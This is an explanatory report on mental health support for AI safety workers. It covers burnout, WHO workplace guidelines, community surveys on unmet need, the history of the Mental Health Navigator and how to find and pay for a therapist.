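# Support programs and workplace practices for sustaining AI safety careers

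## Distress in AI safety work and the kinds of help on offer

People who work in AI safety try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Their work includes technical research, such as testing models and studying how they work inside, as well as policy, governance and advocacy. They often report burnout, guilt and trouble switching off from work. Since 2019, a small number of services have appeared to help them, mostly therapist directories, peer-led groups and coaching. Employers can also help, mainly through workload, leave, health benefits and how managers behave.

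### Who does the work

The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 technical and 500 non-technical, up from about 400 in 2022. These numbers are rough because they rely on intuitive guesses for each organization, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. The author acknowledged in the comments that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be too low. One commenter noted that every revision had raised the numbers for earlier years and suggested that the current total could be too low by 50 to 100%.

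The help available to people in AI safety depends on their working arrangements, which vary widely. Safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work for large employers, which often provide an employee assistance program (EAP), an employer-paid service offering short-term, confidential counseling and referrals. Most nonprofits are tiny. The 67 active technical organizations in the 2025 count, which include the company teams, average about nine safety staff each. Governments run their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Fellows spend weeks or months in a research or training program and then apply for their next position. Independent researchers live on grants and have no employer to set their hours or approve their sick leave.

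Many of the support services grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many AI safety workers come from this movement, which had a forum for announcements, a fund for community projects, and members willing to answer long surveys about their mental health. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* (2019), based on a survey that Danica Willbanks ran, concluded that telling people about existing resources looked more promising than paying for therapy directly, and recommended making a list of those resources. Within months, a volunteer service called the Mental Health Navigator began compiling one.

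Because of that origin, much of the data on AI safety workers comes from a wider population. The 2026 survey discussed in a long interview by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, included people working on factory farming and on building the EA community as well as on existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or permanent collapse). The earlier community surveys did not aim to be representative either. Respondents to the first one reported mental health diagnoses far more often than national populations do, and its analysis could not establish whether this was because the movement attracts people with disorders or because the survey did. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* cites the larger and more representative EA Survey of 2022, in which most respondents described the effect of their involvement on their mental health as neutral or good, though people who had left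 after bad experiences were probably missing from it. Distress is common among people who answer surveys about it, but nobody has measured how common it is across the AI safety field.

### Burnout, chronic strain and clinical disorder

The World Health Organization's (WHO) definition of burnout is narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost any kind of misery at work. *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed", with three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO lists burnout among the reasons people contact health services but does not class it as a medical condition, and it applies the term only to work. This definition suggests that help for burnout has to include some change to the work. If the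 stress comes from the job, two weeks of leave may restore someone's energy, but they then return to the same backlog.

Chronic strain is a lasting difficulty with rest, motivation and boundaries in people who still function and have no diagnosed disorder. It is easy to miss because someone who cannot enjoy a Sunday may still meet every deadline. The help likely to work is fairly ordinary, and a psychiatrist may have little to add. It includes skills for stopping work and handling guilt, peers who do not admire overwork, and a manager who stops sending requests at midnight.

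A clinical disorder, such as depression or an anxiety disorder, meets diagnostic criteria and needs assessment and treatment by a qualified clinician, sometimes with adjusted duties or time off work. A group led by a lay facilitator (a trained volunteer without a clinical qualification) can accompany that treatment but should not replace it.

A person can have more than one of these problems at once, and exhaustion from burnout looks a lot like exhaustion from depression. Low mood that persists well away from work is a reason to suspect something beyond burnout, but a program organizer can't make that diagnosis, so every service in this area, however informal, needs a way to refer people to a clinician. Mistaking depression for strain is the worse error, because a depressed person who gets a resilience workshop may go untreated, while a strained person who lands on a therapist's waiting list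 loses some time.

### The job, the manager and the individual

Help can target the organization, its managers or the individual. Organizational interventions change parts of the job, such as workload, deadlines, staffing, hours and how much say people have in their work. Manager training teaches supervisors to notice and respond to distress, point people to help and adjust the stressors they control, but not to act as therapists. Individual interventions offer therapy, coaching or skills training. The best-known source of methods for individual interventions is cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on distress by changing thoughts and behavior.

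The standard reference on all three is the WHO (2022) guidelines on mental health at work. The WHO panel gave each recommendation two separate ratings. The rating for certainty of evidence ranges from "high" (the true effect almost surely lies close to the estimate) to "very low" (the panel had very little confidence in the estimate). The rating for strength of recommendation is "strong" if the panel was confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, and "conditional" if it thought they probably do.

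| Where it acts | What WHO recommends | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Changing working conditions that put mental health at risk, including with workers' participation | Conditional | Very low |
| Job | Reasonable adjustments for workers with mental health conditions | Strong | Very low |
| Manager | Training managers to support workers' mental health | Strong | Moderate |
| Individual | Stress-management skills for all staff, for example from mindfulness or CBT | Conditional | Low |
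| Individual | Similar methods, or problem-solving training, for workers already in distress | Conditional | Very low |
| Individual | Opportunities for exercise for all staff | Conditional | Very low |
| Individual | Training staff in mental health awareness | Conditional | Very low |
| Return from absence | Clinical care, alone or with help directed at the work | Conditional | Low |

WHO's evidence ratings for manager training apply to particular outcomes, so they don't justify spending the whole budget on it. WHO found moderate-certainty evidence that training greatly improves managers' knowledge, and high-certainty evidence that it slightly reduces stigmatizing attitudes. It also found high-certainty evidence that training has only a very small effect on the mental health of the people those managers supervise. One study found a substantial rise in workers seeking help. Other evidence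 suggested that the effects of a single training fade after about six months. An employer can therefore be fairly sure of getting better-informed managers, but should expect little change in workers' symptoms from training alone.

Changes to the job, by contrast, have been tested in only a few trials, with mixed results. Flexible hours and remote work each had small favorable effects on symptoms. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned whole work units to redesign their jobs together; depersonalization (the detachment found in burnout) and physical symptoms fell, but the other outcomes that WHO had judged important did not clearly change. Rotating workers between heavier and lighter tasks made no difference to their need for recovery at three, six or twelve months. *Mental health at work*, a summary by members of the guideline team (Malik, Ayuso-Mateos and colleagues, 2023), attributes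 the poor quality of this research to the difficulty of evaluating such complex changes. WHO's guideline panel still recommended them, giving critical weight to a much larger body of research that links heavy workloads, low control and poor support to worse mental health. "Very low certainty" here means that hardly anyone has tested these changes well, not that good tests had disappointing results.

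The panel strongly recommended adjustments such as extra time for tasks, more frequent breaks, regular supportive meetings and a gradual return to duties. In observational studies, workers who received adjustments kept their jobs 7 to 24 months longer than those who did not, but the deciding factor for the panel was the United Nations disability convention, which calls on the states that have joined it to ensure reasonable accommodation at work. National law and workplace policy put that into effect. In most countries, workers with mental health conditions have a legal right to adjustments, so employers there should treat providing them as a duty.

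Individual interventions have been tested in more trials, with modest results. Mindfulness programs moderately reduced distress, though the evidence is of low certainty, and CBT slightly improved symptoms. Digital programs had small effects on stress, depression and burnout, and in one review only 45% of participants completed them. Workers also dislike individual programs that are offered alone. Malik and colleagues report that staff take this as a sign that their mental health is solely their own responsibility, which is why WHO wants such programs combined with changes to the job and to management.

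The panel made no recommendation on two popular measures. It could not tell whether the benefits of screening staff for mental health conditions exceed the harms, and it found no evidence that general leadership training improves health. WHO's separate guidelines on stress-related conditions strongly recommend against using psychological debriefing, a session held soon after a traumatic event to go back over it, to prevent later symptoms. This advice is relevant to staff who handle disturbing material.

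None of this evidence comes from AI safety. WHO's reviews drew almost entirely on high-income countries, where most of the field works, but the studies of manager training usually took place in medium-to-large organizations, which are not typical of the field. A nonprofit with nine staff may have a single manager, who is also the founder and the person under most strain. WHO suggests that small employers pool their resources for training. The guidelines also have separate recommendations for health, humanitarian and emergency workers, who face traumatic events more often than most, and WHO says these may apply to other occupations with unusual risks. Each employer will have to judge whether testing dangerous models makes AI safety one of those occupations.

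### How to read the studies

Most studies of support programs measure symptoms with short questionnaires. The PHQ-8 scores symptoms of depression from 0 to 24, and the GAD-7 scores symptoms of anxiety from 0 to 21. Higher scores on both mean worse symptoms, but a high score is not a diagnosis.

To compare results across questionnaires, researchers convert them to an effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

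The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If the average PHQ-8 score is 8 among people who took a course and 10 among people who didn't, and the standard deviation is 5, then *d* is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

How to interpret a reported improvement depends on who the participants are compared with. A before-and-after comparison measures the same people before and after a program, with no untreated group. This design costs the least and is the most likely to overstate a program's benefit. People tend to sign up when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Those who drop out may never fill in the last questionnaire. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs peer-led groups, reports that participants in its CBT Lab had roughly 20 to 30% fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. This figure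 describes how participants changed, but it doesn't show how much of the change the program caused.

A randomized trial estimates how much of an improvement is due to the program by assigning people to it at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. The comparison group is often a waitlist control, made up of people who will receive the program later and whose scores in the meantime show what happens without it. Suppose that participants' average PHQ-8 score falls from 12 to 8 while the waitlist's falls from 12 to 10. Half of the participants' improvement would have happened without the program. With a standard deviation of 5, the effect size (*d*) is 0.8 in the before-and-after comparison, which is large, but 0.4 in the trial.

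A trial that uses a waitlist as its control can make a program look better than it is, because people who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. Randomizing individuals is also of little use for testing a new deadline policy, which applies to a whole team at once. Researchers then have to randomize many teams, and a field with a few dozen small organizations will struggle to supply enough.

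### Support in the field from 2019 to late 2026

Most of the dates up to 2025 come from the history that Mental Health Navigator published of its own service.

- 2019: Willbanks surveys 303 members of the EA community about their mental health.
- October 2019: the Mental Health Navigator opens as a pilot, with public lists of resources and a volunteer guide.
- 2021: a second community survey draws 352 responses, according to *2021 EA mental health survey results*.
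- October 2021: the EA Infrastructure Fund gives the Navigator a grant to hire a part-time project manager.
- 2023: the Navigator, Rethink Wellbeing and High Impact Psychology run a third survey, on mental health and productivity.
- October 2023: the Navigator becomes a registered charity in the UK.
- Early 2024: the Navigator closes its one-to-one advisory service for lack of volunteers and money.
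- 2025: the Navigator splits into a general website and a separate directory of therapists and coaches for the EA community.
- February 2026: Rethink Wellbeing opens a further community survey, announced by Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre (2026), in *How Are EAs Really Doing*.
- June 2026: Rodriguez (2026) records the 80,000 Hours interview on sustaining motivation in work on existential risk.
- Summer 2026: a resident at Constellation, a workspace that many AI safety organizations share, describes burnout there in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*.
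- September 2026: the Financial Times reports that several AISI staff are on sick leave and in counseling for stress, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), in *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박*.

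## Working out what help people need

Before an organization pays for therapists or workshops, it should find out what its people struggle with, what help they already have and why they don't use more of it. Several surveys cover parts of this, but none sampled AI safety workers at random, and the most widely quoted figure on unmet need is usually cited for something it doesn't show.

### What people in high-stakes work report

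The most recent numbers come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, and his team ran for his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez gives the total as about 80. Respondents worked on AI safety and several other causes. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. Greenberg did not explain how his team had found them when he introduced the survey. This matters because an invitation to talk about psychological challenges will appeal most to people who have them.

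Respondents ticked the problems they faced from a list. The median person ticked six.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

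Fifty-two percent said these problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression.

The sample is too small to rank the top five problems. With 80 respondents, a share of 68% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and that doesn't account for bias from who chose to answer. The burnout figure also reflects a broader meaning than the WHO definition. Greenberg said people can use the word for anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

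Still, the overall pattern is mostly chronic strain, and that should affect what an organization does first. If two-thirds of a team can't stop thinking about work in the evening, changes to hours, deadlines and managers' habits, along with training in how to stop, would address the problem more directly than a larger therapy budget. Some people will still need a clinician, probably more than the survey suggests. The survey covered only two disorders, so it could have missed trauma or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and someone on sick leave with severe depression is unlikely to fill in a form about their job.

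Needs also seem to change over a career. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described early excitement that gives way to a constant low-grade state of emergency, with compulsive checking of the news, and then to cycles of intense work and exhaustion. Some people also increasingly feel that nothing they do matters. These are a few clinicians' impressions of people who sought treatment, but they are a reason not to assume that new fellows need the same help as ten-year veterans. Stepping back from the work is not always a relief, either. Some respondents told Greenberg's team that their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that the form had no option to say that the work had improved their mental health.

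### Unmet need and the 74% figure

The three earlier surveys of the EA community asked more directly about care. They went to different people and used different questions, so they can't show a trend.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (published in 2019) | 303 volunteers from the community | 45% had a diagnosis; 71% had one or suspected one |
| 2021 | 352 people, in a survey aimed at those who were struggling | 45% were not getting the care they needed, 38% were, and 16% needed none |
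| 2023 | About 187 people interested in mental health or productivity | 26% got the support they wanted; 60% got it partly |

Rethink Wellbeing has given two figures for unmet need. Its *Overview*, a 2023 fundraising document, put it at half of affected community members and credited the first survey. Rethink Wellbeing later told donors that in 2023, 74% of members "affected by mental health issues" reported unmet needs, and it repeated that figure in its program announcements for 2025 (*12 Weeks to Feel Better and Do More Good*) and 2026.

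The 74% almost certainly comes from the 2023 survey, in which 49 of about 187 respondents said they received the support they wanted. The other 138 make up the 74%. The question went to all respondents, not just "those affected by mental health issues", and 58% rated their own mental health as good or better. Most of the 138 answered "partly", and some explained that they didn't need much support. Some of those who answered "no" said they could manage alone or didn't want help. The data fairly support only the much weaker claim that about three-quarters of a self-selected group would have liked more or better support of some kind.

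The *2021 EA mental health survey results* give a better estimate, because respondents could say they needed no care. Excluding the 57 who said so, 157 of the remaining 289 (54%) disagreed that they were getting the care they needed. That is close to the "half" in the older fundraising document. The survey was meant for people who were struggling, so an employer can't use this figure to estimate how many of its whole staff lack the care they need.

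Rethink Wellbeing's early 2026 survey was meant to update all this, with results due in April or May. In June, the list of forum posts by the nonprofit's founder, Inga, showed an extended deadline but no results.

### What stops people from getting care

The write-up of the 2021 survey lists difficulty finding useful information as one of the most common obstacles, and plays down money and stigma. The answers support the claim about information better than the claim about money and stigma. About 55% found it at least moderately challenging to find useful information, but 59% said that stigma held them back at least somewhat, and 17% said moderately or more. Because the answer scales differ, we can't tell from these figures which barrier is bigger.

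The question about money had a different flaw. Respondents rated how often mental healthcare caused them financial difficulty, and 55% answered "never". But someone who decided against therapy because of the price would also answer "never". The write-up notes this possibility for the 65 people who had not sought care but thought they could have benefited from it. In free-text answers, people mentioned cost, American therapists who don't take insurance, and long waiting lists in Germany and the UK. Some had tried care through their employers and not found it helpful.

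A list of therapists is a sensible, cheap thing to fund first, but it isn't enough for someone who can't pay or can't get an appointment. People also need to know the list exists, and only 27% of those asked in the 2021 survey had heard of the Mental Health Navigator.

People's stated interest in a type of support is a poor guide to whether they will use it. In a 2023 survey, support groups, counseling, retreats and individual psychotherapy each interested 41 to 43% of respondents. But 85% said they would be less likely to use a program that took more than four hours a week, and 90% said the same of one that cost more than $100 a month. The CBT Lab can be free but takes about five hours a week. One coach who has worked with the EA community for nearly five years reported only about a dozen inquiries from it outside conferences, and fewer than half led to coaching. An organization deciding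 between a group program and a therapy allowance should ask what people have already tried and when they stopped.

### Whether involvement makes people worse

All of these surveys drew people with an interest in mental health. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events, instead used the broader 2022 EA Survey in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, which gives a generally favorable picture of how involvement affects people. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, broke down the answers and found no significant differences by gender, race, level of engagement or focus on near-term or long-term causes. People who were newer to the movement, younger or still students reported slightly larger improvements.

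The piece offers two plausible reasons: shared values make friendships easier, and deciding which problems to work on gives people permission to stop worrying about the rest. It also notes that the survey missed many of the people who left and had no comparison group of similar people who never got involved. The survey may also be out of date, because worry about existential risk has grown since then.

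*EA is bad for mental health* takes the opposite view and blames the pressure to maximize one's impact. It describes students in an introductory reading group who already felt they had to justify not doing more. This is one critic's memory of one group, but it shows how the pressure could reach people before they have a job in the field.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2022 question was about belonging to a movement, while Greenberg's team asked about job strain. Someone can make most of their friends through the movement and still lose sleep over a deadline. Job strain matters more for an employer. A positive average also would not help the minority whose mental health got worse, and the Centre's own staff say they have met such people and at times been among them.

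### Bespoke or ordinary help

In August 2026, people on the movement's online forum argued over whether people in AI safety need their own kind of mental health support or are experiencing the ordinary strain of an ambitious early career.

The case for ordinary strain rested on a comparison with academia, using figures that an AI model had gathered. In an international survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey who had thought of leaving or cutting back. Among 302 Australian PhD students, 42% had frequent imposter thoughts, compared with 60% in Greenberg's survey. On this argument, if the rates are similar, long hours, weak boundaries and competition for status may explain much of the distress. Attributing the distress to the importance of the work flatters the people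 doing it. It also delays help, because someone has to build a specialized service first, while universities have spent decades testing remedies for the same complaints.

Others replied that academia is a strange benchmark because it is notorious for poor mental health and has known about the problem for decades without fixing it. They argued that if AI safety is better funded and its people do no better, something else must be harming their mental health, such as years of thinking about catastrophe. One response was that people in the field are less comfortable than this argument assumes, since many move between short-term posts much as postdocs do.

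The comparison is weak evidence for either side because the measures differ. Ticking "imposter syndrome" on a list doesn't require having such thoughts frequently, and leaving is a bigger step than cutting back. The two groups may also differ in clinical symptoms. A meta-analysis cited in the same exchange found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of PhD students and of anxiety in 17%, whereas Greenberg's team found very few likely disorders. A sound comparison would require giving the same questionnaire to AI safety staff and to people in similar jobs elsewhere, which nobody has done.

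Greenberg's list of problems doesn't settle the question either. The most common ones occur in any demanding profession, and the ones most specific to existential risk (hopelessness and fear of death) rank lower. But an ordinary complaint can have an unusual cause. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", since there is always more need in the world, and a lighter workload would not fix that.

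Ordinary help does seem to fail in one case. In a common CBT exercise for anxiety, the therapist asks the client to weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. This works well if the thought is that a friend who hasn't texted back must be angry. Greenberg pointed out that it is useless or even harmful for someone who has studied the evidence on AI risk for years and still finds it alarming. A therapist who knows this can work on how the person responds to the fear, such as how often they check the news. The therapist needs some briefing for this, and perhaps a page of background from the client, but doesn't need a new kind of therapy.

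Most people don't insist on more than that. In the 2023 survey, 93% said that a therapist, counselor or coach familiar with EA was unnecessary, or nice to have but not required. Free-text answers in 2021 were split, and some people preferred to talk to someone outside the community. An organization should start with ordinary help, which it can put in place this month, and pay for specialist knowledge where people report that ordinary help has failed them. It could also ask where people are based, since someone in San Francisco may have hundreds of colleagues nearby, while a remote researcher elsewhere may know nobody who takes the subject seriously and would find a group of peers from the field hard to replace.

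### Surveying a small team

A validated scale is a questionnaire that researchers have already tested, so an organization can compare its scores with published ones. Examples include the PHQ-8 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. The PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. This suits an anonymous survey, where nobody could follow up on a worrying answer. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory is free and scores exhaustion from work separately from general exhaustion.

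In a team of eight, though, these scales are a bad idea. Suppose the average PHQ-8 score is 5, a total of 40. One person leaves, and the remaining seven repeat the survey and average 3, a total of 21. If their scores haven't changed much, anyone can work out that the person who left scored about 19 out of 24. Questions about age, gender or role make people even easier to identify. The 2021 survey's write-up merged countries with less than 1% of responses into "Other" for this reason, but a team of eight has no group large enough to merge into.

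It is safer for several small organizations to pool their staff, have an outsider collect the answers, and report scores only for the whole pool. A team on its own can skip symptoms and ask about the work and the help on offer:

- How often in the past month did you work longer than you meant to?
- Which part of your job would you most like to change?
- Could you take a week off without coming back to a week's extra work?
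- If you needed a therapist, would you know how to find one and who would pay?
- What help have you tried, and why did you stop?

In a team this small, even these answers can reveal who gave them, so the outsider should summarize them without quoting anyone.

The community surveys gave people who were fine no way to say so, which is an easy mistake to repeat. The 2021 list of problems had no option for needing no support, Greenberg's team forgot that work might help people, and the 2026 community survey at first had a compulsory question without a "none" option. Answers can also depend on wording. In the first survey, people rated whether mental health resources were an effective use of the community's money, then rated a negative version of nearly the same statement, and only 30% answered consistently. It is worth testing a survey on two or three outsiders first and keeping it to five minutes.

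Before asking anything, the organization has to say who will see the answers. Answers are anonymous if nobody can tell who wrote them, and confidential if somebody can but promises not to say. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) promised anonymity on its form, but the survey's announcement called responses confidential. The form's other promises are worth copying: only combined statistics would become public, the raw data would stay private, and people could skip any question or stop at any time. A team of eight usually can't honestly promise anonymity and should offer confidentiality instead, with a named outsider holding the answers. The organization's form should also list a crisis line.

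Some people won't disclose problems on a survey, whatever assurances they are given. Mental Health UK's *Burnout Report 2026* (2026) found that many young workers keep quiet about their stress. The charity's trainers report, however, that young workers value regular check-ins on workload when managers make it safe to talk. In a small team, these check-ins may reveal more than a survey.

Finally, the director should promise to report back by a set date and say beforehand what could change, such as deadlines, the benefits budget or messaging at night. If no deadline can move, it is better not to ask about deadlines, because people who describe an impossible workload and then see nothing happen will be less candid next time.

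## Getting people to a therapist and paying for it

Someone who decides to see a therapist has to find names, check who is taking clients, talk to one or two of them and work out who will pay. People give up at each of these steps. In the *2021 EA mental health survey results*, 88 of the 238 people who answered the question (37%) said that getting the care they needed over the past year had been fairly or very hard. Some wrote that they struggled to navigate the system at a low point, which is often when people start looking for a therapist.

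### When to skip the search

Someone in danger needs faster help than a therapist directory can provide. *Resources On Mental Health And Finding A Therapist* tells people who are suicidal, or too depressed to read through options, to call a helpline or see a doctor. Anyone in immediate danger needs the emergency services. In the US, 988 reaches a crisis line. In the UK, 999 is for emergencies and 111 is for urgent health advice. Someone who has lost touch with reality or can no longer look after themselves also needs urgent assessment, even if they don't ask for it. A colleague who notices should stay with them, in person or on the phone, until someone qualified takes over.

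People with low scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire may still need help. The same guide suggests considering a doctor's visit if the score is above 10, but warns that people who think about suicide constantly can score quite low. Only one of the nine questions is about such thoughts, and it accounts for at most 3 of the 27 possible points.

Organizations that give staff a list of support lines should say what each one is for. The Mental Health Navigator distinguishes crisis lines for emergencies, warmlines for people who need someone to listen, and helplines for information. A remote team needs numbers for every country where its members live.

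Location matters for treatment too. *How to Find and Choose a Therapist* points out that local therapists know the services nearby, which is important for people who may have trouble staying safe between sessions or may need a day program or residential care. An online therapist on another continent is a poor choice for them, even one who understands AI well.

### From the decision to a first appointment

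For everyone else, the same guide suggests writing to three to five therapists and arranging two or three free consultation calls of 15 to 20 minutes. The first message should ask whether the therapist is taking new clients, can legally treat someone in that location, and accepts their insurance. Some therapists will be full, and a person who writes to only one may wait a week for a refusal and then have to find the energy to start again.

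Many people in AI safety move around, which can interrupt therapy because therapists must be authorized to practice wherever the client is during the session. A fellow who leaves Toronto for three months in Berkeley may have to stop seeing their therapist just as the pressure rises. A fellowship can warn people about this in the acceptance letter, while they still have time to make arrangements.

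Directory entries also need checking. According to *A step by step guide to finding a good therapist*, some therapists list every issue they are familiar with, including ones they have no training in. For a specific condition, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), it is worth asking therapists what training they have in treating it and how many clients with it they have treated.

Saying no to a therapist can also be awkward. Hannah Boettcher is a clinical psychologist who mainly treats people trying to do good with their careers. In *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (Rodriguez, Moore and Harris, 2023), she said therapists expect people to shop around and would rather lose a client than keep one who finds the work unhelpful. She also advised clients to agree on goals early and to say so if they can't tell what a session is for. Some respondents to the 2021 survey had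 expected therapy to be quick and found it wasn't, so it is worth asking on the first call how long clients usually stay.

Finding a therapist and arranging payment involves a lot of clerical work, and a friend can do much of it. They can draft the message to therapists, phone the insurer and keep track of who has replied. An employer can let people do this during working hours without asking why.

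### The Mental Health Navigator, 2019 to 2025

The Mental Health Navigator began as an attempt to do this work for people. In Danica Wilbanks's first community survey, 30% of respondents thought they could benefit from such a service. The pilot opened in October 2019 with public lists of recommended resources. Wilbanks staffed it herself as a volunteer and planned to give it five hours a week. She would listen to what someone needed, look up options that suited their location and insurance, and help them make a plan. She had trained in mental health first aid and suicide prevention, and told people she was not a psychologist.

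The case for the pilot rested on navigation services elsewhere. By follow-up, 70% of clients in a Canadian program that served about 300 people had reached the services their navigator suggested, though some would presumably have done so without help.

The October 2021 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for a part-time manager to build a worldwide volunteer network in six months. The Mental Health Navigator (2022) reported 19 new volunteers, including six for the one-to-one service. That service had helped 13 people since October and about 26 in the previous two years, for a total of about 39 since it opened. All the recent feedback was positive, but it doesn't show how many users went on to get treatment.

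By then the service had already stopped taking people. It closed in February 2022 because it held sensitive information about clients in many countries and had to comply with all their data protection laws. It also wasn't a legal entity, so an unhappy client could have sued the manager and the volunteers personally. Fixing these problems took far longer than the six months the grant covered. The service worked through its waiting list in early 2023 and opened to everyone that September. On legal advice, it now used only UK-based volunteers.

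Soon after the Navigator became a charity in October 2023, most of the volunteers on its advisory service moved to new jobs. The charity could not afford the £400 to £500 it cost to recruit and train each replacement. Emily Jennings, the trustee who ran the service, could not keep it going alone, so it closed permanently in early 2024. Between late 2023 and early 2025, two of the trustees also went through personal crises, and the charity did little beyond routine website updates.

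Replacing all six 2022 volunteers would have cost at most £3,000, so a modest grant could have kept the service open a little longer. But volunteers would have kept leaving, and the service still depended on one person's health and spare time. Anyone who wants to revive it should pay at least two people for a few hours a week and base them in an organization that already has insurance and procedures for handling confidential data.

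In the 2025 split, the general site, now called MentNav, kept the bank of free and low-cost resources and dropped its focus on EA. The list of therapists and coaches for the EA community moved to a separate site run by Julia Wise, who had managed the list before. There are no plans to bring back the advisory service. The Mental Health Navigator considered replacing it with a chatbot but doubted that this would help, and noted that general AI models had become useful for finding resources. A model can produce a shortlist, but someone still has to check that the therapists on it exist, are licensed and are taking new clients.

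### What a listing tells you

The field's other well-known list, the Psychiat-List, is older. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in AI safety, launched it in January 2019. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), so many people had asked him for a recommendation that he copied and extended a list by another community member, Anisha M. The Psychiat-List collects professionals with whom members of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that overlaps with EA, have had good experiences. At first it was short and covered mostly the San Francisco Bay Area. *Resources On Mental Health And Finding A Therapist* later noted that some of its prices were out of date and that most of the therapists didn't take insurance.

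The therapists on both lists are unvetted. The Navigator checked the books, apps and services in its resource bank before adding them, but published recommendations of therapists unedited so that people could review therapists openly. Providers could also add themselves, and entries submitted through MentNav's form went online immediately. A listing therefore means only that someone, possibly the therapist, submitted it. Clients should check the therapist's license with the state or national regulator, which usually takes a few minutes.

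Lists like these also go out of date, as happened to a third list, for the Bay Area, after its compiler moved away. An organization that maintains a list should email everyone on it twice a year and remove those who don't answer.

### Spare places and unmet need

Providers say they have room for more clients, but workers say in surveys that they aren't getting enough help. *Every EA should at least try coaching and/or therapy* (2026), written by a coach, counts 80 coaches and therapists in the EA community. Nearly all offer a free first session and many adjust their fees to income, yet the people who need them most don't come.

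Both can be true, because the spare places may not be the ones people need. The 80 include coaches, who can't treat depression. When the Mental Health Navigator relaunched its table, only a handful of providers took insurance and most were in the US or UK. One user complained that it was hard to filter for providers charging under $100 an hour. A researcher in Berlin who wants a German-speaking therapist covered by public insurance might find nobody suitable among the 80.

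Few people use the Mental Health Navigator to look for a provider. In September 2023 it reported 92 providers and an average of 141 visitors a month, or about 1.5 visitors per provider. If one visitor in ten contacted a provider (a guess), each provider would hear from a new client about twice a year on average. A coach who got so few inquiries would reasonably conclude that few people want help.

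The coach's post goes too far in claiming that cost is no obstacle because trainee therapists need clients and introductory sessions are free. An introductory session helps people choose a therapist, but treatment starts afterwards. Trainees can be a good option for mild problems, but someone still has to find one.

Someone could find out how much room there is without a large study by emailing every provider on the list and asking how many new clients they could take this month, at what price, where, and for which problems. If most of the openings are for coaching at $200 an hour, adding more names won't help, and money would do more good as therapy subsidies or as pay for someone to match people with providers.

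### What a therapist who knows the field does differently

Greenberg objects to weighing the evidence with a client who has spent years studying it. One thing the therapist can do instead is work on how the client responds to the fear. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about a friend who flies regularly and is still afraid of flying. Repeated exposure usually reduces fear, but this friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather. Someone who reads every piece of AI news may be stuck in the same way. The danger from AI may be real, but refreshing a news feed at midnight does nothing to reduce it, and a therapist can say so without arguing about the danger. Greenberg suggests picking a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest.

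Boettcher has clients schedule a "worry time" in their calendar to think about the risk properly and plan anything they can do about it. If they can't do anything, they sit with the grief or talk to someone. If the worry comes up at another time, such as during a concert, they remind themselves that they have time set aside for it tomorrow. A therapist who considers the fear irrational could teach the same technique, but the client would probably notice the therapist's opinion.

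Therapists need to take similar care with guilt. Six respondents to the 2021 survey said they had trouble finding therapists who accepted their values or whom they could trust, and some had met therapists who treated the wish to do as much good as possible as a sickness. Boettcher takes that wish seriously and examines the rule people build on it, that any unused energy is a moral failure. People who follow this rule use up their well-being as soon as they gain any, so they are always nearly exhausted. A client can keep the goal of doing good and still see that the rule is a poor way to pursue it.

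Another psychotherapist, who works with people in AI safety, has described six typical clients with the details changed. Bella is frightened that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, and her therapist makes her more anxious by treating the fear as irrational. Alex left a job at a company working on aging, believing AI will either solve the problem or kill everyone, and wonders whether flossing is worth it. Chang lives far from the main hubs and has nobody to discuss AI safety with. Dmitry overworks until he collapses and doesn't recognize it as burnout. Ezra keeps getting rejected for jobs. Francesca finds the arguments for existential risk sound but doubts herself when eminent scientists dismiss them.

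Only some of these people clearly need a specialist. Any competent therapist should recognize Dmitry's burnout, and Ezra's trouble is largely the job market. Chang may need friends more than treatment. A therapist who can't take the premise seriously will struggle to help Bella and Alex. These are one clinician's illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each problem is. Boettcher, who also treats many people worried about existential risk, said in 2023 that this worry was seldom the main reason they came to her.

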